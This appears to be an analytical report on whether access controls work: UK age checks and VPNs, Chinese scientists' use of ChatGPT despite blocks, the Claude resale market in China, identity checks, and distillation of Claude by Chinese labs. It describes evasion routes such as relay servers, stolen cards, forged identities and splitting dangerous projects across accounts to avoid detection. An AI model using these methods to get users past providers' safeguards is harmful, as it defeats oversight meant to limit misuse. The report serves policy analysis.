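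Many people evidently turned to VPNs when Britain's age checks began. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), published in July by Ofcom, the communications regulator, puts daily VPN app users at 1.2 million before the checks and 2.2 million afterwards, with the higher level lasting. These figures come from a different data supplier and replace Ofcom's first estimates, in which daily users doubled to around 1.5 million and then fell to 900,000 by November 2025. The first estimates suggested that the rise was mostly temporary. The change of supplier therefore changed the conclusion about whether the rise lasted, which is probably the most important thing to know about it.

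Ofcom estimates that daily visitors across about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third over the same months. The fall was sharp at sites that introduced checks. Visitor numbers changed little overall at sites without checks, but ten of the 17 such sites that Ofcom examined gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000.

Part of that drop of a third may not be real. The traffic data miss anyone who connected to a VPN before opening the site, so some people who seem to have stopped visiting were still doing so through a VPN. The data also can't separate children from adults. Adults seem to account for a good part of the fall, since 47% of those in a charity's survey cited by Ofcom said they were watching less pornography. Some may have been glad to watch less, but the law was not meant to keep adults out.

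### Why VPN counts are not counts of evasions

Britain has about a million more daily VPN users than before the age checks. This increase doesn't measure how many people are evading the checks, or how many of them are children.

People use VPNs for many reasons. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a study for the British government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026 and found that 26% had ever used a VPN. The most common reason users gave was keeping their activity private (30%), while 22% said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Among current users, 43% said a parent paid for their VPN, which suggests that those parents knew about it.

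Many people who use a VPN to avoid an age check are adults, whom the check was never meant to exclude. A 40-year-old, for example, may not want to show a passport to a pornographic site. Ofcom could not tell what proportion of the rise in VPN use came from children.

The count also misses most evasion. In BMG Research's survey, 39% of children said they had got round an age check, but only 10% of all children had done so by making themselves appear to be in another country. The most common approach was pretending to be older, usually by giving a false date of birth to a site that asked for nothing else. And 53% had chosen a site, app or game because it had no check or an easy one.

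VPN use is hard to measure by survey. BMG Research asked about "settings or tools" that change a child's apparent location, to avoid teaching evasion to children who hadn't thought of it. About 4% of children said they had used these to pass an age check, though they had not reported any VPN use earlier in the same survey. Some may have changed a device setting rather than used a VPN, and others may have become more candid as the survey went on.

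Children get past the stricter checks less often. Ofcom reports that 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got round one in the past year, and it warns that some will not have admitted it. The figure is also low because many children have never met a strict check. In BMG Research's survey, only 45% had. If that share applies to Ofcom's respondents, about 11% of those who had met a strict check said they had got past one. Some of the others presumably did not want to.

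Ofcom's best evidence comes from software that recorded which sites 8- to 14-year-olds visited. In one month, 8% of them opened a pornographic site. Of these visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that the children often met an age check and left. Half of the children who opened a pornographic site went only to sites with age checks, while the other half, 4% of all the children, reached at least one site where pornography was openly available.

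If all of the 8% were looking for pornography, the leak rate was about 50%. That figure is approximate because some will have arrived by accident and a few may have got past a check. But it suggests that the main leak for younger children is through sites that ignore the law, which they can find with an ordinary search. Ofcom takes much the same view, that the checks work on individual sites that use them properly but not yet across the whole industry.

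Making the existing checks stricter can't fix such a leak, and could make it worse by driving more people to the other sites. AI developers face the same problem when only some of them restrict an ability, as Anthropic argued about the order against Fable 5.

### Traces of ChatGPT in scientific papers

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. In the early months, anyone opening an account needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested how well these requirements worked by looking for ChatGPT's style in preprints, which scientists post online before journal publication.

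The version of ChatGPT available at the time overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish paper abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. The classifier uses four standard statistical methods to estimate the probability that ChatGPT helped write an abstract, and flags the abstract if the average of the four estimates is above 50%. They trained one version for bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and another for arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science.

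In their tests it was more accurate than two popular commercial detectors, including on 70 published papers whose authors had declared using AI for writing. It still makes mistakes. Any preprint from before ChatGPT's release that it flags is almost certainly a false positive, so these preprints provide a simple way to measure how often it wrongly flags text.

By August 2023 the classifier was flagging about 12.6% of all preprints. It flagged 22.29% of those from China and 11.07% of those from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. After subtracting false positives, the shares are roughly 20% for China and 7% to 9% for the countries with legal access.

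Bao and colleagues also estimated the gap between preprints whose authors all lacked legal access and the rest, allowing for subject and month.

| | Biology and medicine | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, countries without access | 2.35% | 2.77% |
| False positives, countries with access | 2.01% | 4.45% |
| Gap, 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | 0.0 points | −2.1 points (not significant) |
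| Gap, 30 November 2022 to March 2024 | +7.9 points | +2.2 points |

A positive gap means that use was higher where OpenAI did not offer the service. Bao and colleagues treat the short early period as the cleanest test, because ChatGPT was then the only major chatbot open to the public. They found no significant gap in that period in either group of archives. Most of the −2.1-point gap on arXiv probably comes from the classifier rather than the block, because even before ChatGPT existed, the share of papers wrongly flagged was 1.7 points higher for countries with access.

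The early period is also a weak test of the block, because few scientists were using ChatGPT yet. In biology and medicine, excluding computational fields, the classifier at first flagged about 2.6% of papers from countries with access, compared with about 2% before ChatGPT's release. Real use was therefore probably below 1% of papers. Even if the block had stopped every scientist in China from using ChatGPT, the gap between China and those countries would have been too small for the study to detect.

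Use was high enough to measure in the later months, but by then ChatGPT had competitors. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, opened to the public at the end of August 2023, so the last seven months of data include papers whose authors could legally have used it. The August comparison avoids this problem. Bao and colleagues also argue that ChatGPT remained dominant throughout, because it accounted for about 90% of Google searches for language models. But China blocks Google, so those searches are weak evidence of what people there were using. People in China could also have been running LLaMA's leaked weights by the spring of 2023.

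Even so, a classifier trained on ChatGPT's writing patterns flagged many Chinese papers before any Chinese chatbot was widely available. The most likely explanation is that many Chinese scientists were using ChatGPT.

### Did the restriction on ChatGPT fail?

Bao and colleagues show that many Chinese scientists used ChatGPT despite the restriction, and conclude that it was ineffective in science. To know whether it had any effect, we would also need to know how many would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had let them.

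Suppose that ChatGPT really did help to write 20% of Chinese preprints in August 2023. The leak rate then depends on a number that nobody observed:

| Share of Chinese preprints that would have used ChatGPT without the block | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% |

Demand for ChatGPT is probably higher in China than in most countries with access. Scientists nearly everywhere have to publish in English, and ChatGPT is most useful for this to people who didn't grow up speaking English. Many authors in countries with access, such as the United States and Britain, need much less help.

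Bao and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the comparison using only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Over the whole period, use was still 2.2 points higher in the countries without access, but there was no significant difference in the early months.

This helps but isn't conclusive, because more than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the test mostly compares one country with its neighbours. If Chinese scientists were keener on ChatGPT for other reasons, such as stronger pressure to publish or more enthusiasm for new software, that would hide an effect of the block. But for the block to have halved use in China, demand there would have had to be about twice as high as in the neighbouring countries, which is possible but seems a large difference. The block probably stopped fewer than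 half of the Chinese scientists who would have used ChatGPT on their abstracts, and may have stopped very few.

This result probably doesn't carry over to the general public. Scientists are well educated, many have contacts abroad, and a better-written paper can help their careers. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may be more willing and able to get around a block than people in other jobs. The Beijing students were also far more likely than the average internet user to have got past the firewall.

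The share of papers written with ChatGPT also overstates the share of scientists who had access, because only one author needs it to polish an abstract. If each member of a team of five independently has a 5% chance of being able to use ChatGPT, the chance that at least one of them can is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. LLaMA's weights were likely to leak for the same reason, since only one recipient had to share them. Colleagues tend to share tools and habits, so the overstatement would be smaller in practice, but the share of scientists with access could easily be well under 20% even if 20% of papers used ChatGPT.

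A scientist polishing an abstract needs a model for only a few minutes, and it doesn't matter much if the connection drops or the account disappears the following week. A company building a product on a model needs constant access for years. A block could therefore do almost nothing to stop the scientist and still cause the company serious trouble, even if the company can buy access through middlemen.

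A better test would follow the same people before and after a block changes, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did in Italy. In July 2024, OpenAI took further steps to block API traffic from China and other unsupported places. Comparing the same Chinese users just before and after that date would remove most of the differences between countries. However, Chinese users had legal alternatives by then, so a fall in their use of ChatGPT could mean that they had switched to a local model rather than stopped using AI.

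For a developer that mainly wants to keep its model from rival laboratories, the results for scientists are more relevant than the estimates for the general public. Engineers at an AI company have at least as much skill as the scientists in these studies, and much more to gain from getting around a block.

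## Resale of Claude and other American models in China

Anthropic has tried harder than its American rivals to keep people in China from using its models, yet resellers there openly sell access to Claude, often for around a tenth of the official price. Much of the discount comes from things that have little to do with the restriction, such as shared subscriptions and fraud, and some buyers don't get the model they paid for, so these cheap sales don't show that the restriction is worthless.

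### Anthropic's successive restrictions

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. A new customer needs a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, has published two investigations of how people in China get past these barriers.

The ownership rule of September 2025 targeted companies. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a firm to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever it operates, and that a subsidiary could use Claude to improve its parent's AI. The blogger gogoduck912 cites an estimate that the rule cost Anthropic "low hundreds of millions" in annual revenue. If that is roughly right, Chinese-owned companies had been spending heavily on Claude.

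Anthropic introduced identity checks for Claude in April 2026. Its first notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*, covered "a few use cases". By August the company had added checks on organisations. Under a policy in force since 12 November, using Claude from an unsupported country or reselling access can trigger a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

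Anthropic excludes users by location, which these passport checks don't establish. A Chinese citizen living in London is a legitimate customer, and someone in Beijing may hold a foreign passport. Anthropic therefore also has to look for signs of location, which a determined user will try to disguise.

The ownership rule is also hard to enforce, because Anthropic has to find out who controls an account. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises press reports from July 2026 that Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore-based business. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, adds that reports also named ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, and that Anthropic stepped up detection in response. The reports about Ant rely on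 unnamed sources, but if they are accurate, the company was using a route that Anthropic had banned in September 2025, and its staff presumably got the real Claude without a reseller.

### Who sells access and who buys it

In spring 2025, shops on China's largest online shopping site were selling Claude under its own name. Qian found in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that the most popular Claude seller had made more than 50,000 sales, including about 7,000 repeat purchases. Many sellers had long experience topping up game accounts or getting around regional restrictions on other software, and one had been on the site for 14 years. Reviews suggested that many buyers were computing students.

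The Chinese government was not trying very hard to stop the resellers. It had explicitly banned only ChatGPT, whose sellers had to disguise their listings. Qian notes that resellers also break Chinese law by offering AI services without registering them, but that the authorities leave most small ones alone. The risk grows with the size of the business, which may help explain why there are so many small resellers.

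By 2026 the trade had split into specialised jobs. Suppliers obtain accounts in bulk, and the phone numbers and payment methods needed to open them. Resellers run servers outside China that accept customers' requests, pass them to Anthropic as if they came from an ordinary account, and return the answers. The customers include individual programmers, companies that use Claude internally, developers who build it into their own products, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale.

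Almost nobody does all of these jobs. If Anthropic closes a reseller's accounts, the suppliers still have other accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude, so another reseller can start up within hours, according to Qian. Qian relied partly on public discussions and informal conversations, so the general picture is more reliable than any single detail.

Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 of the resellers' servers in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). Those first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company held more than about 11% of them, so no single host could shut down much of the trade.

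The number of businesses or users cannot be inferred directly from the number of servers, because one business can run many servers and a group of friends can run one for themselves. Team Cymru looked more closely at one cluster, where over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to 304 servers, or about 13 addresses per server. The same ratio across all 80,000 servers would give about a million addresses, but the cluster may not be typical, one address can connect to several servers, and a whole office can share an address. The market is evidently large, but this evidence is too weak to estimate what share of Chinese programmers use it.

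### Why access costs a tenth of the official price

Resellers in Qian's 2026 investigation commonly charge one yuan (about 14 US cents) for tokens that Anthropic sells for one dollar, a discount of roughly 86%. Some offers are as low as 10% or even 5% of the official price.

Resellers keep their prices low in several ways. Willison (2026) summarises a separate investigation by Matt Lenhard, which found that resellers exploit free trials, pay with stolen credit cards, and use chargebacks, getting the bank to reverse a payment after they have used the service. Qian also describes resellers splitting up subscriptions, using discounts meant for companies or universities, passing off cheap models as expensive ones and, allegedly, selling their customers' data.

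| Source of the discount | Does the buyer get the real model? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits collected through many accounts | Yes | Qian and Lenhard both describe it |
| One subscription shared among many customers | Yes | Qian describes it from public discussions |
| Stolen cards, chargebacks and stolen accounts | Yes | Investigators have documented cases, but nobody knows the share of the market |
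| A cheaper model sold under a better one's name | No | Tests support it at a few services |
| Sale of customers' prompts and answers | Yes | Unverified as a regular business |

Resellers can offer large discounts just by sharing subscriptions, without using stolen cards or substituting a different model. Anthropic charges a flat monthly fee for some plans, and a heavy user can get far more usage from one than the same money would buy through the API. If a $200 plan allows usage that would cost $2,000 through the API, a reseller who sells the full allowance at 10% of the API price covers the fee.

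Resale prices don't measure how hard it is to get round Anthropic's block. A reseller's price has to cover the cost of access, the extra cost of evading the restriction, and a profit, minus anything earned from the customer's data. Only the cost of evasion reflects the restriction, and if access is nearly free, the price can be low even when evasion is expensive. A fair test would compare the price in China with the price of equally dubious access in a country that Anthropic serves, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

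One shop's price list from 2025 is better evidence, and it suggests that the restriction made official access more expensive. Qian found the shop offering an official Claude Pro account, with a VPN included, for 199 yuan ($27) a month, about a third more than the $20 Anthropic charged. Access to Claude Pro through an unofficial website cost 65 yuan ($9), less than half Anthropic's price. The list comes from a single seller and predates the identity checks.

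The claim about customers' data is the hardest to check. A reseller's server handles every prompt and answer, and records from programming sessions are especially valuable because they contain real engineering problems and Claude's solutions. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers use low prices to attract customers and make their real profit from these records. Qian reports this but says no one has verified whether resellers do it systematically or who buys the records. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate publicly, but their source is unclear and they may not have come from resellers.

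China's Ministry of State Security made a similar accusation in June 2026, warning that some resellers kept users' data without adequate encryption (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). In an English translation of the notice, *AI Transfer Stations*, the ministry says that leaks of private data and resale of data happen "from time to time". The ministry has its own reasons to discourage developers from sending code to American companies, so its warning is only modest evidence.

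### Tests of what the resellers deliver

The best evidence on quality comes from Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German computer-security research centre. They started with the 92 research projects described earlier, 21 of which had used a reseller, and searched public code for other projects using the same services. They found 17 services that appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university had set up one of the 17, possibly one of those 15.

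Zhang and colleagues ran detailed tests on only three of the services, between September and December 2025. Qian's 2026 article mistakenly reports that they audited all 17. They tested eight models through each service, 24 connections in total, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. The models came from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. None was a Claude model, so the audit can't show how often buyers of Claude are cheated.

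Eleven of the 24 connections failed the fingerprint test of the model's identity. Only four passed all the checks, which also covered accuracy, the general pattern of answers and the steadiness of response times.

| Service (the audit's label) | Price of OpenAI's models | Failed the identity test | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same as official | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| E | About 28% below official | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
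| H | 9% above official | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Test errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures. When the team set up connections whose real model it knew, the fingerprinting wrongly flagged about 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest connections would produce fewer than one failure on average.

Still, 45.83% overstates how often the services replaced an American model with something worse. Six of the 24 connections were to DeepSeek's models, which are legal in China, and four of those failed. Seven of the 18 connections to American models failed, but in four of those the fingerprint matched a newer or more capable model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller would rarely have a reason to do that, although one of the four connections cost about seven times the official price.

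In the remaining three of 18 connections, an American model appeared to have been replaced by a clearly weaker one. Two were sold as GPT-5, but their fingerprints resembled that of a small Chinese open-weight model. Fingerprinting may have misidentified the substitute, because accuracy on competition mathematics was only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, and such a small model should have done far worse.

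Gemini-2.5-flash's medical examination score fell from 83.82% to about 37%, probably from a different cause, because the model passed the fingerprint test at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. On the same questions, GPT-5-mini scored about 80% through service A in the first run, compared with 79% through OpenAI. A customer who got good answers from one model could therefore wrongly conclude that the whole service was reliable.

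Paying more did not clearly get buyers more faithful service. The service with the lowest prices for OpenAI's models had the best record, but the comparison is biased in its favor because the team chose connections that the service labelled as official. The service also sold cheaper versions, some of which it openly described as degraded or distilled. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis refutes the idea that a higher price buys more faithful service, but 24 connections from three sellers are too few to refute it.

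Most prices in the audit were also close to official ones, so it is weak evidence about services that charge 10% of the official price. Their customers could well fare worse, since a seller earning so little per request has more reason to cut costs. But a reseller using free credits or stolen accounts may not need to swap in a cheaper model.

An unreliable model can ruin a researcher's results, while for a programmer it is mainly a nuisance, because the code either works or doesn't. When Zhang and colleagues tried one jailbreak on Gemini-2.5-flash, the official model scored 0.90 on a scale of harmfulness and the resold versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested the model through a reseller would have overestimated its safety.

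Buyers can lose the service altogether. Two of the 17 services shut down during the study and two more before the team finished writing, and customers had research projects that depended on them. The team had not contacted the services and doesn't know why they closed. Bans by American developers, Chinese enforcement or ordinary business failure could have caused the closures.

Buyers in China can therefore still get American models despite the restriction, but with drawbacks that include lower quality, weaker privacy and less reliable service. These matter little to a student who wants help with homework, but a bank or a rival AI company may be much less willing to send its code through an anonymous person's server. This gives large firms a reason to prefer overseas subsidiaries.

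### Tracing misuse through a reseller

When a request comes through a reseller, Anthropic sees the reseller's server and account but not the customer behind them. Some safeguards still apply, because the request has to reach Anthropic's computers to get an answer from the real model. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons should block them whoever is asking.

Resale mostly weakens Anthropic's response after it detects misuse. If 50 customers share an account and one of them uses it for crime, closing the account interrupts all 50 for a while, and the criminal can continue through another account. An investigator who asks Anthropic for the user's identity will get details of an account that a supplier opened under someone else's name. Qian also notes that a user could split a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts.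 Anthropic has a system for finding patterns across accounts, and it has caught a network producing spam, but it could link those accounts because their prompts were similar.

Qian argues that a terrorist could use the same route as a blocked programmer. That seems right, although a capable criminal could have opened an account with a false identity anyway. The resale market makes access cheap and easy for people without such skills. It also makes them harder to spot, because Anthropic's block pushes large numbers of harmless programmers towards the same servers. Anthropic would avoid this drawback of restricting by region if it sold to verified individuals in China, but it would then have to accept the risks that led it to impose the block.

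Resale leaves some records of who asked what. The reseller may keep the prompts, and most of the services in the CISPA audit took payment through Chinese payment apps, so the Chinese authorities could presumably trace many buyers. A careful terrorist might hesitate to give a plan to a reseller who may sell it. But none of this helps an American provider, which has no access to those records.

Providers can look for the servers. Team Cymru gave the affected AI companies the addresses it had found, according to Markovic. Blocking those addresses would disrupt many resellers at once, until they moved. In the sample of traffic sent directly to Anthropic's API, 17 servers sent 58 times as much data as they received. That pattern could mean automated mass querying, but programming tools also send large amounts of code to get short replies, and Team Cymru could not read the requests. Even obviously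 resold traffic may therefore not show what its users are doing.

### Have identity checks reduced the supply?

A week after Anthropic announced the identity checks, The Information reported that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up had suddenly lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The co-founder didn't know whether the new rule was the reason, and switched to OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, which did not require identity documents.

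By November the checks seemed to be reaching more people, with inconsistent results. EconoTimes collected reports from users who had submitted Chinese passports. One user passed a check on 31 October but lost their account after a second check on 12 November, while others kept theirs. Because the reports come only from users who chose to post, they don't show how common either outcome was. In the April article, Qian said she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering a check.

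The resale market shows no clear sign of shrinking. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reported that people in China were posting their impressions of Fable 5 soon after Anthropic released it in June, two months after the checks began. In October, The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, put the price of American models in China at 10% of the official price, about what Qian had found in April. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported that the market had expanded rapidly.

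This evidence is weaker than it seems. 안 was writing about The Information's story, and IANS was probably summarising it too, so the three articles may amount to one investigation. Team Cymru's count of 80,000 servers came in September, and there is no comparable count from before the checks, so it can't show whether the number grew. A steady price could also hide a fall in quality, if resellers compensated for lost accounts by swapping in other models more often.

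An identity check adds to a reseller's costs, but how much depends on how long each account lasts. Qian reports that suppliers use forged documents or recruit people in poorer countries to pass checks in person, a claim based partly on informal conversations. For a sense of the cost, she cites the black market around Worldcoin, a project that identified people by scanning their eyes, where scans sold for under $30. Suppose a verified identity for Claude costs a supplier $30:

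| Usage sold before Anthropic closes the account, at official prices | Cost of the identity as a share of that usage |
|---|---|
| $100 | 30% |
| $300 | 10% |
| $3,000 | 1% |

If a reseller charges 10% of the official price, identity costs equal to another 10% of the official price would double what the reseller has to charge, while costs of 1% would hardly matter. An identity check is much more useful if Anthropic can also spot resold accounts quickly, because the reseller then has less usage over which to spread the cost of each identity. The people who lend their faces for the checks may suffer more than the reseller, since a criminal could reuse their documents to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

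Anthropic's success at closing individual accounts may have helped the resale market grow. WIRED reported that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account going with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method, but that Anthropic often suspends users who take the same precautions. Some of those users presumably turn to resellers, who can spread the cost of lost accounts over many customers.

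The checks have probably made it harder for individuals in China to keep their own Claude accounts, without noticeably reducing the supply from resellers. Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing how many checks it has made and how many accounts it has closed, but it had released neither figure by 12 November. Outsiders could test the same resellers every few months and track the price of a genuine, unshared account, which would rise if verified identities were becoming scarce.

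## Copying a model's abilities through mass querying

A developer can acquire some of a rival model's abilities without stealing its weights by sending the model a large number of requests and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation plainly works, but it is much less certain how much it has contributed to Chinese AI.

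### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that answers the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The developer collects requests on whatever it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. Each remaining answer, paired with its request, becomes a training example. A training program then runs the examples through the student and adjusts its weights so that the teacher's answers become more probable. For a request x and an answer y, training lowers this quantity:

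−log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer y to request x. The quantity falls towards zero as this probability approaches one. With enough varied examples, the student also gives similar answers to requests that were not in the set.

The training set need not be large. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and having a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found the project while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne published the review as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once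 and can keep reusing it.

A teacher can also write practice tasks or mark the student's work for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and a program rewards the better attempts. The student may then find solutions that the teacher never gave.

Copying a teacher model this way doesn't reveal its weights, but its developer still loses some of their commercial value. The student can have a different size and design. It learns what the answers demonstrate, such as how to break a programming problem into steps, but may learn little about subjects the requests didn't cover. The teacher's safeguards mostly don't carry over. Some are separate classifiers that run alongside the teacher, and the student's developer has to choose to build its own.

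Distillation is generally legal, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission, and its regional restrictions already barred Chinese companies from using Claude.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies.

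| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers against set criteria, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax, the least famous of the three, accounted for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek for about 1%.

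According to Anthropic, the companies got access to its models through the same kind of resellers that serve ordinary Chinese programmers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that other firms had seen some of the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and metadata from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence against MiniMax is the strongest, because Anthropic watched the campaign as it happened and compared its timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

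Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Its American rivals OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. All three American companies compete with the developers they accuse. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, and none of them appears to have replied publicly in detail since.

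The answers were probably cheap. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, sixteen million exchanges would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million tokens, the official price for Anthropic's mid-sized models at the time. They might cost a tenth of that through a reseller. Long coding sessions could cost many times more, but even $10 million would be modest for a company training a leading model.

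### How governments responded

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. PBS (2026) reported that he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. The memo imposed no penalties, but according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), it promised to share information with American AI companies, help them develop defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible.

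The government had stronger measures available but mostly did not use them. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions on them. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. By mid-October the United States had still not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

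Anthropic told senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. This was well over the total for the three companies accused in February. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six companies: Alibaba, the three accused in February, StepFun and Z.AI. It added that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

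China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne's story.

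In October, members of both parties in Congress proposed federal guidance on defending against distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Guidance may help smaller AI companies, but it does not deter companies that copy models.

### How much the copying contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The September advisory called distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed the official's view, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

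The agencies inferred that distillation was central largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those two features show that the companies badly wanted the answers, but not how much the answers improved their models. The public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company, even according to a Just Security analysis that supports sanctions.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, came out in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that. Three of them, including GPT-5, did not exist until after mid-2025. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions, but the list can't explain the original R1.

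The number of queries is a poor measure of how much ability the copying model gains. The Shanghai researchers built a training set from 5,000 answers, while a company could collect millions of near-duplicates and gain little from most of them. One exchange might be a long programming session and another a single score out of ten. Some exchanges may not have been for training, since the advisory reports that MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool for its own software development. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have improved its models more than several million improved MiniMax's.

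To measure how much copying helps, a developer would train two versions of the same student model, one on the copied answers and one on the best data otherwise available to it. Anthropic has published part of such a comparison. It trained one student on the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote before answering, and another on summaries of that reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026).

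The full reasoning was evidently valuable, since the student without it failed on about 44% more of the tasks. But the reported results include no score for the student before distillation, so they don't show how much it gained overall. Some assumed starting scores show how much this matters:

| Assumed score before copying | Gain from full reasoning | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries still give |
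|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

Copying helped initially weak students enormously and initially strong ones much less. Hiding the reasoning removed only a fifth of the benefit for weak students but most of it for strong ones. Leading Chinese developers start with strong models, so the lower rows are probably closer to their situation.

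The timing of one accusation suggests that copying mostly happens late in a model's development. On 22 July, CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported that a senior official had accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3. Fable 5 had come out 43 days earlier, and Anthropic had switched it off for 19 of those days to comply with the government's order. Training a very large model from scratch usually takes months. If the accusation is right, Moonshot must have added Fable's answers to a model that was already largely built, perhaps with help from older Claude models.

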